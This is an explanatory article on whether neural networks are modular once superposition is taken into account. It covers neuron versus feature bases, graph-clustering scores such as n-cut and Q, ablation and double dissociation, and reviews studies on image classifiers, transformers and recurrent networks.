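# Modularity in neural networks under superposition: neurons, features and interaction bases

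## What are neurons, features and modules?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the multipliers on the connections between layers. Training sets the weights automatically, so the people who build a network do not choose what each part does, and usually they do not know. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the numbers and weights inside trained networks. Among other things, they look for modularity. A network is modular if it splits into parts, called modules, whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network.

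Whether a network looks modular depends a good deal on what we treat as its smallest parts. There are reasons to doubt that neurons, the obvious choice, are the right ones.

### Activations and their coordinates

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A layer with 500 neurons produces 500 numbers, which can be treated as a single vector, a point in a 500-dimensional space. Writing a vector as numbers requires a basis, which is a set of axes to measure it along. In the neuron basis, each axis is one neuron's activation. The computer stores the layer in this basis, but other bases describe the same vector just as well. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, rotating the axes 45 degrees counterclockwise gives the same point coordinates of about 2.8 and −1.4. The rotation doesn't change the network, and reversing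 it recovers the original activations.

Whether the choice of axes matters depends on what the network does next. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU leaves the point (3, 1) unchanged, but it would replace the second of the rotated coordinates with zero, so the neuron axes are special there. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. In other parts of a network, no axis is special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Multiplying all of them by an invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the weights that follow would give a network with different coordinates and identical behaviour. The paper uses the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis.

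Transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain both kinds of space. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. They all take their input from the stream and add their results back to it, so at any depth the stream is the token's starting embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's, while the MLP handles each token separately. The MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the token's vector, σ is the nonlinear function, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and the neurons sit between the weight matrices W₁ and W₂. Each neuron therefore measures the stream along one direction and adds some amount of another direction to it,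 as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes in detail. The neurons form a privileged basis for the middle of the MLP, but the residual stream has no privileged basis.

Mapping a transformer's connections is difficult because no single stored weight links a neuron in layer 3 to a neuron in layer 10. The strength of their link depends on how much the direction the earlier neuron adds to the residual stream overlaps with the direction the later one reads, and it has to be calculated by multiplying weights together. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these products virtual weights. The paper also points out that the stream is crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber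 its dimensions a hundred to one.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in a layer's activation space. "The text is in French" might be one, or "there is a curve facing left". The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector moves along the feature's direction, and when several features are present their contributions add up:

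h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation vector, each f is the strength of one feature and each w is its direction.

The definition of a feature is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad, and counting only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network might discover before we do. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a more testable definition, in which a feature must predict when a concept is present and changing the feature must change the behaviour that goes with the concept. The second condition matters because one can often read a property from the activations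 that the network never uses. Not every feature is a simple direction, and the survey lists several known counterexamples, including features that spread over multiple interacting subspaces.

It would be most convenient if each neuron matched one feature. Elhage and colleagues imagine an ideal image classifier with one neuron for the colour red, one for left-facing curves and one for dog snouts. Some neurons in real vision models are like this, but such neurons seemed rare in the large language models they had studied by 2022. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, were much more common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

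The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A 500-dimensional space has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. If such a layer represents 5,000 features, some of their directions must overlap, which causes interference. Measuring the vector along the French direction, for example, also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present.

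Training can still favour superposition because most features are sparse, meaning absent from nearly every input. Few sentences mention a city, and even fewer also contain program code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). The layer stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂. One ReLU detects the first feature when h is positive, and another detects the second when h is negative. This fails only when both features are present and cancel to zero. If p is one in a hundred, that happens on average once in 10,000 inputs, whereas storing only the first feature would cause an error on one input in a hundred. Without the ReLUs, the best linear reading recovers only half of each feature's variance, however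 rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues observed the same tradeoff in trained networks. They trained a very small ReLU network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

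Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles, each matched to one neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues likewise report work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The difference matters for the search for modules because a change of basis can give every feature its own axis if the features are merely rotated, but not if they are in superposition, where there are more features than axes.

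Measurements in the neuron basis mix up what a layer represents with how it arranges that information across its neurons. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) quantify this effect in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* for two networks that have exactly the same features but pack them into neurons in unrelated random ways. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, their formula gives a similarity score of about 0.1 out of a maximum of 1, so comparing the networks' activations would suggest that they have almost nothing in common.

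### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If there are more features than axes, representing them takes an overcomplete set of directions, meaning more directions than the space has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a set, called a dictionary. Its encoder turns a layer's activation vector h into a much longer list z that is almost all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of the dictionary directions weighted by z. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the amount of activity in z. The dictionary entries are candidates for the network's features. The researcher chooses how many entries there are, so a dictionary with 16 million entries is not evidence of 16 million features.

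A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output, again through a long list that is almost all zeros. An SAE describes the network's state at one place, while a transcoder describes a step of the computation, which makes it easier to say how features affect one another. As Shi and colleagues explain, the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to another in a later layer is the first feature's current activation times a fixed number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. This number applies to the original network only as far as the transcoders approximate it accurately.

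### Structural and functional modularity

People use the word "modular" for two easily confused properties, which Béna and Goodman (2025) distinguish in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. A network is structurally modular if its parts are densely connected inside, with few connections between them. It is functionally modular if each part does something distinct and damage to one leaves the others working.

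One can assess a network's structure from its weights alone, for instance by treating it as a graph and computing how cleanly it separates into parts. Assessing function requires an experiment, most often an ablation, which removes a part (usually by setting it to zero) to see what changes. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use the double dissociation, a standard that neuroscientists apply to brain injuries. Removing part A must harm one task and spare another, and removing part B must do the reverse. Either result alone would be weak evidence, since the harmed task may just be the more fragile of the two.

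A network can score high on structural modularity even when its modules are only weakly specialised in function. Béna and Goodman built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module its own image of a handwritten digit. The right answer depended on both digits, but in principle each module could recognise its own digit and exchange a single bit with the other, about whether the two digits were both odd or both even. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present, and tested how far each module specialised in its own digit. The usual score for structural modularity, Q (the share of connection weight inside the groups minus the share expected by chance), is here (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), so it cannot exceed 0.5. Even when Q was above 0.4, which means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections remained, specialisation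 was weak. It rose sharply only when the modules were almost completely disconnected from each other. These are toy networks of 50 neurons, and specialisation also depended on other things, such as how short of neurons the network was and whether the two digits varied independently. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports a similar result for networks trained under pressure to cluster their weights, where accuracy fell and the clusters took on no meaningful roles.

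Conversely, Saha and colleagues argue that a network can have separable functions even when its individual neurons show no specialisation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that modularity arises in language models as it does in human cognition, even though very different pressures shaped the two.

Interpretability researchers would like networks to have both structural and functional modularity. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons that might interact. If it is divided into a thousand modules of a thousand neurons each, only about 500 million pairs lie inside modules. If the links between modules are weak enough to neglect at first, a researcher can study one module at a time. *NeurCAM* (2024) takes a similar idea from statistical work by Murdoch and colleagues, in which a model is modular if a person can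 interpret a meaningful portion of it independently of the rest. Structural modularity would justify ignoring the rest, and functional modularity would give the portion a meaning. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) looked for groups of neurons with strong internal and weak external connections, in the hope that such groups might make networks easier for engineers to understand.

Suppose a language model handles place names and dates with two separate computations that run through the same layer of 100 neurons, and nearly every neuron serves some place features and some date features. A clustering algorithm can split the neurons into two groups of 50, but removing either group makes the model worse at both places and dates. This doesn't show that the network has no modules. In coordinates that gave each feature its own axis, the place features and the date features would form two groups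 with almost no links between them. If the two computations instead depended on each other, there would be no such coordinates, yet the partition of the neurons would look the same. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher needs another way to divide the layer and evidence that the network computes with the resulting pieces.

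## How is modularity measured on neurons and weights?

The most direct way to look for modules is to treat a network as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), with neurons as the nodes and weights as the strengths of the edges. Network scientists have long had tools for finding tightly connected groups in graphs. Daniel Filan and colleagues built a pipeline on this idea in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and reworked it in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). Both papers studied image classifiers. Much of the later work keeps the pipeline's steps but changes one of them, such as what counts as an edge.

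### From weights to a graph

For a network that is a single MLP, the graph's nodes are the input pixels, neurons and output scores. An edge connects each pair of nodes in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. The graph leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs.

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, so each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as one node. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of the filter that maps one to the other.

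The graph depends only on the weights, so a neuron can have heavy edges even if no real input activates it.

### Scoring a partition

A partition divides the neurons into groups. For each group X, let in(X) be the total weight of the edges inside it and out(X) the total weight of the edges that leave it. The volume of the group, vol(X), is the sum, over its neurons, of the weights of the edges attached to each neuron. This sum counts each edge inside the group twice, once for each end, so vol(X) = 2·in(X) + out(X).

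Filan and colleagues score the partition with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of out(X) / vol(X)

Each term of the n-cut is the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, so with k groups the n-cut lies between 0 (no edges cross) and k (every edge crosses). Dividing it by k gives the average share that leaves. Dividing by volume discourages cutting off a single weakly connected neuron, because all of a lone neuron's edge weight leaves its group, which makes its term 1, the maximum.

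The other common score is Q, which Béna and Goodman used on their two-module networks. If m is the total edge weight of the graph,

Q = sum over groups of [ in(X)/m − (vol(X)/2m)² ]

The squared term is the share expected by chance under a null model, a graph in which every neuron keeps its total edge weight but the ends of the edges pair up at random.

A network could have two separate chains, with input 1 feeding hidden neuron 1, which feeds output 1, and input 2 feeding hidden neuron 2, which feeds output 2. All four weights are 1, so m = 4. If each chain is a group, each group has an inside weight of 2, no weight leaving it and a volume of 4. The n-cut is 0/4 + 0/4 = 0. Q is 2 × (2/4 − (4/8)²) = 0.5, the maximum for any partition into two groups.

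The same graph scores badly if we group the neurons by layer. Every edge then crosses a boundary, so the n-cut is 3 (the maximum for three groups) and Q is −0.375. If we group the neurons by chain again and add connections of weight 1 from input 1 to hidden neuron 2 and from input 2 to hidden neuron 1, the n-cut of the chains rises to 0.67 and their Q falls to 0.17.

Putting the whole network in a single group also gives an n-cut of 0, since there are no other groups to connect to. Anyone who uses n-cut must therefore fix the number of groups beforehand, and can only compare scores for the same number of groups. The Q of a single group is 0, so an algorithm that maximises Q can choose the number of groups itself.

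### Finding the groups

A network with a thousand neurons has far too many partitions to try, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly for large graphs. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A, and each neuron's total edge weight on the diagonal of a matrix D.
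2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Take its k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each one assigns a number to every neuron, and neurons with heavy edges between them tend to get similar numbers.
4. Treat each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates, and group nearby neurons with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

With the two chains, two eigenvectors have an eigenvalue of zero, and each can be constant along each chain. All three neurons of a chain then map to the same point, so k-means separates the chains perfectly. For real networks, Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 groups.

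Community detection algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden usually work with Q or a similar score. Louvain starts with every node in its own group and moves nodes into neighbouring groups as long as the score improves. It then merges each group into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. Louvain can produce groups that are not connected internally, so Leiden, its successor, refines the groups before each merge. A resolution setting controls how fine the groups are. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Leiden at six resolutions on the neurons of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, since no single resolution suits every mechanism. Their score, the constant Potts model, adds up the edge weight inside each group and subtracts a fixed penalty for each pair of nodes in it.

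### Are trained networks more clusterable than chance?

An n-cut is hard to interpret without a baseline. If most of a network's weights are near zero, for example, a good algorithm will find groups with few strong links between them, however the remaining weights are arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of each trained network (100 for the ImageNet models), randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, and ran the whole pipeline on every copy. Shuffling keeps the same weight values in each layer, so if the original has a lower n-cut than the copies, the difference must come from how training arranged the weights.

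They trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothing. Some networks had dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. The researchers scored each network before and after pruning 90% of its weights. They also tested convolutional networks, including a mid-sized VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and six large published models trained on ImageNet. The table gives a selection of their results, averaged over five runs except for the ImageNet models.

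| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, dropout, pruned | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
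| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

Pruning lowers the n-cut of the MLPs a lot, but it lowers that of the shuffled copies almost as much, so most of the improvement comes from having fewer weights. Dropout has a clearer effect, tripling the gap between pruned MLPs and their shuffled copies from 0.3 to 0.9. This surprised the researchers, because dropout should encourage each neuron to rely on many others.

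The gaps between trained networks and their shuffled copies are consistent but small. Even in the pruned MLPs with dropout, about 70% of an average group's edge weight goes to neurons outside the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. ResNet-50 was more modular than all 100 of its shuffled copies, but by less than 2%. The 2020 version of the work, which used four groups and 320 shuffles, described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and that description also fits the later results.

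The results are also fragile. Convolutional networks trained on small images were mostly no more clusterable than their copies. L1 and L2 penalties on large weights had erratic effects, and some L2 networks scored close to zero because the algorithm had split off a few nearly disconnected neurons. The researchers retrained those networks until this no longer happened. With two groups instead of 12, no pruned MLP was significantly more clusterable than its copies, although the results for 4, 7 and 10 groups agreed with those for 12.

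Further experiments tested where the extra clusterability comes from. MLPs trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 random images, networks without dropout could memorise the data, and each of the ten was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. Clusterability therefore seems to come with learning something, and the optimiser alone does not produce it. Shuffling only the weights that survived pruning, while keeping the pattern of connections, still gave higher n-cuts than the trained networks had, so the sizes of the remaining weights matter as well as their positions.

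Filan and colleagues also guessed that a network would split into parts if its task did. They put two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. Pruned networks beat their shuffled copies by 0.72 on this task, but by only 0.11 when both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. With clothing images, the two margins were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35 respectively. Training on a mixture of two unrelated datasets, digits and images of vertical lines to count, did not help. The resulting networks had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either dataset alone.

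### Do the clusters do distinct jobs?

A low n-cut is evidence of structural modularity only. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the clusters were also functionally specialized. They ran spectral clustering on image classifiers, split each cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

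The first test removed a piece of the network and measured the loss of accuracy, overall and for each class of image. If a piece handled one class, say dogs, removing it should reduce accuracy on that class much more than on others. The second test used optimisation to generate an image that activates all the neurons of a piece as strongly as possible. A high total activation suggests that the neurons respond to related things. This test also checked whether the network confidently assigned the image to one class.

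The clusters included more highly important pieces than expected by chance, but the typical piece was often not unusually important. Removing a piece from VGG-16, an ImageNet model, reduced accuracy roughly one and a half times as much as removing a random group. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing a random group did. The generated images usually activated the clusters more than random groups, so neurons in the same cluster tended to share input features.

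In every network where Hod and colleagues measured it, the damage from removing a cluster was on average spread more evenly over the classes than the damage from removing random neurons. The clusters therefore failed the study's closest test for a double dissociation, in which removing each part harms one task and spares another. Classes may be the wrong tasks to test, since a curve detector serves many classes, but in that case the study leaves open which tasks the clusters perform. Hod and colleagues present their method as a screen for groups of neurons that deserve a closer look.

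*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) combined the two lines of work into one pipeline and described image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The size of the effects supports "often" better than "highly".

### Clustering by behaviour instead of weights

Hod and colleagues also tried replacing the weights with correlations between neurons' activations, and found no clear difference in the quality of the clusters. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, examined this choice more closely. They defined a module as a group of neurons in one layer that do similar things, and compared four ways of measuring how similar two neurons are:

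- whether their activations vary together across inputs;
- whether they are sensitive to the same changes in the input pixels;
- whether changing them has similar effects on the network's outputs;
- whether the effect of one on the loss (the error that training minimises) depends on the other, which a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian measures.

The first two measures are based on what drives a neuron (upstream), and the last two on what the neuron drives (downstream). Lange and colleagues applied each measure, with and without normalisation, to 249 small networks and searched for the partition of each layer with the highest Q. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and were trained on MNIST under 30 settings of dropout, L1 and L2 regularisation.

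Lange and colleagues wrote down four predictions before starting, and all four were wrong to some degree. They expected dropout to reduce Q by spreading functions over many neurons, but it raised Q more than anything else they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, but neurons within a cluster became near-copies of one another, presumably so that one could stand in when dropout silenced another. They suggest that this redundancy may also explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in Filan's experiments. If so, the most reliable effect in that work has little to do with division of labour, since a network of duplicated neurons can score well even if its groups don't have distinct functions.

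They had also expected the measures to agree about which neurons belong together. The two upstream measures largely agreed with each other, and so did the two downstream measures, but the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones. For example, two neurons might both respond to a closed loop in a digit, while one raises the score for 8 and the other lowers the score for 1. An upstream measure would group them, but a downstream measure might not. Untrained networks showed a similar split, and training narrowed it only slightly.

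All these results come from small networks on one easy dataset, so they are weak evidence of how modular larger networks are. But they raise a more general problem, which is that a layer's modules are not well defined until someone specifies what makes two neurons similar. Lange and colleagues also doubted that Q's random graph is the right baseline for groups of similar neurons, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) makes a related objection for layered networks, in which edges run only between neighbouring layers.

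### What happens in transformers?

Transformers are harder to draw as graphs because the number of attention connections grows with the length of the text. The graph therefore has no obvious size, and with only one token, attention has no information to move between tokens. For these reasons, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a project from a 2022 AI alignment training programme, set aside graph scores such as Q at the start of its search for modules in OPT, a family of language models that Meta released openly.

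The project then looked for bottlenecks. If modules exchange only short summaries of what they compute, then at some point in the network only a few independent numbers should matter. Their count is the rank of the matrix that describes how every output of a block responds to every input. This method also failed. The residual stream carries the input past every block, which hides any bottleneck in the model as a whole. Single attention blocks showed no clear bottleneck, and the matrices soon became too large to compute, requiring about 1.4 terabytes of memory for a text of 768 tokens.

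In the end the project compared activations. It gave the 125-million- and 2.7-billion-parameter models ten texts (four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code) and measured the cosine similarity between the texts' activation vectors at each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the later layers, texts of the same kind tended to have similar activations, especially the papers, though the news articles did not. The write-up reports no strong evidence for or against modularity. Ten texts are very few, and we would expect similar texts to produce similar activations even in a network with no modules.

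Studies from 2025 and 2026 avoid the problem with attention by clustering only one kind of part, or by linking parts according to what they do. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) applies Filan's pipeline separately to each MLP block of a vision transformer. Spectral clustering divides each block's graph of 768 residual-stream inputs, 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs into 12 groups. The paper concludes that pruning makes the weights more modular but leaves the computation unchanged. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* makes a graph of GPT-2's 144 attention heads and links those that communicate through the residual stream. Louvain found five communities with a Q of 0.283, and ten runs with different random seeds gave broadly similar groups. The model's five induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, were grouped together in every run.

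Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, clustered whole blocks of weights in three models of the Llama family, linking blocks that mattered for datasets testing the same skills. Each community had its own mix of skills. But training only the community that matched a skill did not clearly improve accuracy more than training an equal number of random blocks. Grouping skills by the blocks they relied on also did not recover the categories of cognitive science, such as memory or language.

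Results for individual neurons are mixed. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) concludes that neurons linked to rare words in GPT-2 and Pythia are spread out and do not form clusters. This fits poorly with its own scores, since the rare-word neurons had a higher Q than random neurons in all four models for which it gives figures, for example 0.39 against 0.17 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.27 against 0.18 in GPT-2 XL. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) also concludes that rare-word neurons are spread out and do not form clusters, using 100 random groups of equal size as its baseline.

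Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, clustered the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models by when they are active. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts at the same time to find groups of neurons that are strongly active on matching groups of texts, and it favours groups of similar size. They then trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activity of each module. With ten modules in the largest model, it was right 75% of the time, against 73% for the best standard clustering method and 61% for spectral clustering. This shows that the modules' activity carries information about the topic. Yu and colleagues did not test the effect of removing modules, and their method puts every neuron in exactly one module whether or not it belongs there.

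The strongest evidence that groups of neurons do distinct jobs comes from starting with tasks rather than partitioning the network. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han and colleagues estimated which 0.1% of MLP neurons mattered most for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Replacing the activations of one task's neurons with those from a version of the problem with a different answer lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks from other domains. The separation was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points. GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, separated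 language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

This result is much closer to a double dissociation than anything the graph methods produced, and it holds in the neuron basis. But it covers only the small fraction of neurons that matter most for tasks the researchers chose in advance, and it does not show that these neurons connect more strongly to each other than to the rest of the network.

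## Can a network be modular when its neurons are not?

Scores such as n-cut and Q compare ways of dividing up the neurons. A poor score can mean that a network has no modules, or that its modules don't correspond to groups of neurons. This can happen because the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes, or because the layer has more features than neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) separates these two causes of polysemantic neurons, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes a similar distinction.

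### Modules rotated off the axes

In the two-chain network from the previous section, each input reaches its own output through its own hidden neuron. With weights of 1, the chains score an n-cut of 0 and a Q of 0.5. Suppose that the hidden layer applies no nonlinear function, and mix its two activations with the matrix

M = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

If the inputs are x₁ and x₂, hidden neuron 1 now holds (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and hidden neuron 2 holds (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Multiplying by M again restores x₁ and x₂, because M is its own inverse. So if M is the weight matrix both into and out of the hidden layer, the network still copies each input to its own output.

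Every input and every output now has an edge to both hidden neurons, and all eight edges have weight 1/√2, or about 0.71. With the same two groups as before, each group has two edges inside and four that leave, so half of its volume leaves, the n-cut is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and Q is 0. No other partition gives a higher Q, because a group with a hidden neurons and b inputs or outputs contributes −(2a − b)²/64, which is never positive. Comparing the network with shuffled copies doesn't reveal any modularity either, since shuffling weights of equal size leaves the graph unchanged.

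Ablating neurons is just as misleading. Setting hidden neuron 1 to zero turns the outputs into (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2, so both are wrong, and setting hidden neuron 2 to zero also ruins both. If we instead remove the part of the hidden activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, output 1 falls to zero and output 2 stays exactly right. Removing the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, does the reverse, so the two ablations give a perfect double dissociation. The two modules are still there, but each is now a subspace of the activation space (a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat slice) that doesn't line up with any neuron.

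The trick needs a linear hidden layer, so it would not work in the middle of an MLP. Training can still produce modules that don't line up with individual neurons in a nonlinear layer, as it does in some of the recurrent networks discussed below.

### Features in superposition

Now place three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

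Shi and colleagues work out when the features can be recovered, assuming their strengths are never negative. If only feature 1 is present, with strength t, measuring the activation along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU removes the two negative readings, which recovers the feature exactly. If two features are present with equal strength, this method recovers the right two, but at half strength. If all three are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features.

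Suppose a layer represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart in the space of two neurons, and each feature drives its own output. Whenever at most one feature is present, the network behaves like three separate chains. Splitting the neurons into two groups puts one in each, so a feature fits inside a group only if its direction lies along a neuron's axis. The axis directions are multiples of 90 degrees apart, so at most one feature can lie on an axis, and at least two always involve both neurons. Rotating the layer keeps the angles between the features the same, so it can't align more than one of them with an axis.

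A linear map that changes angles also fails. The three directions add to zero, so w₃ = −w₁ − w₂. Any linear map that sends w₁ to (1, 0) and w₂ to (0, 1) therefore sends w₃ to (−1, −1), which has a nonzero component along both axes.

Ablation cannot isolate one feature here either. If we remove everything along w₂, feature 2 disappears, but features 1 and 3 are recovered at only three-quarters of their proper strength. In the rotated two-chain network, by contrast, removing one module left the other unchanged.

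Under superposition, features are spread across shared neurons, so a partition of the neurons will cut through features, however the features relate to one another. If a layer of two neurons represents three features, a graph needs three nodes to give each feature its own. A low modularity score Q on the neurons is therefore weak evidence that the features lack modules, and a group of neurons with a high Q may still contain only pieces of features.

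### When neurons are still meaningful

Features in superposition can each lie within a single neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron that represents both Python code and romance novels, which no other neuron represents. The two rarely occur together, and other parts of the network can use context to distinguish them. Similarly, two neurons can represent four features, with two features pointing in opposite directions along each neuron's axis. Both neurons are then polysemantic, but putting them in different modules doesn't split any feature. However, features that share a neuron end up in the same module whether or not they belong together.

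A network's activation function can affect whether its modules line up with individual neurons. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back into themselves at every time step. The networks learned 15 short tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction and responding after a delay. When activations could not be negative, groups of neurons specialised in particular computations, and silencing one group mainly harmed the tasks that needed its computation. Networks with the activation function tanh, whose values range from −1 to 1, grouped the tasks in similar ways, but the groups did not line up with individual neurons.

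Driscoll and colleagues attribute the difference to interference. Computations that might disturb each other need orthogonal subspaces. Two non-negative activation patterns are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both, because the products in their dot product cannot cancel, so keeping the computations apart requires separate neurons. If activations can be negative, patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though they use the same two neurons.

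### Testing subspaces instead of neurons

Saha and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They take the activation vector of a layer, h, multiply it by a matrix T, and divide the coordinates of the result into three blocks. One block is for function A, one is for function B, and the residual block holds everything else. The method has three levels, which differ in the matrices they allow:

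- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it can separate A from B only if they use different neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space and keeps all lengths and angles. This level would find the modules in the mixed two-chain network.
- An invertible matrix may also stretch and shear the space. It can separate directions that are not at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The method limits its condition number, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any direction divided by the smallest.

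Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so each level contains the one before. The strictest level that works shows how the network arranges the two functions.

For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained T together with two linear readouts. One had to produce the right answers to task A from block A alone, and the other had to produce the right answers to task B from block B alone. This objective encourages each block to contain enough information for its own task but does not penalize information about the other task, so they had to test the separation afterwards by ablation. At every time step, they converted the network's activations into the new coordinates, set one block to zero, converted back and let the network continue.

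They summarise the outcome in a double dissociation index:

index = max(0, min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B))

Here s_A is the accuracy task A loses when its own block is removed, and c_A is the accuracy it loses when the other task's block is removed. The index is the smaller of the two tasks' s values minus the larger of their c values, and it is zero unless both s values exceed both c values.

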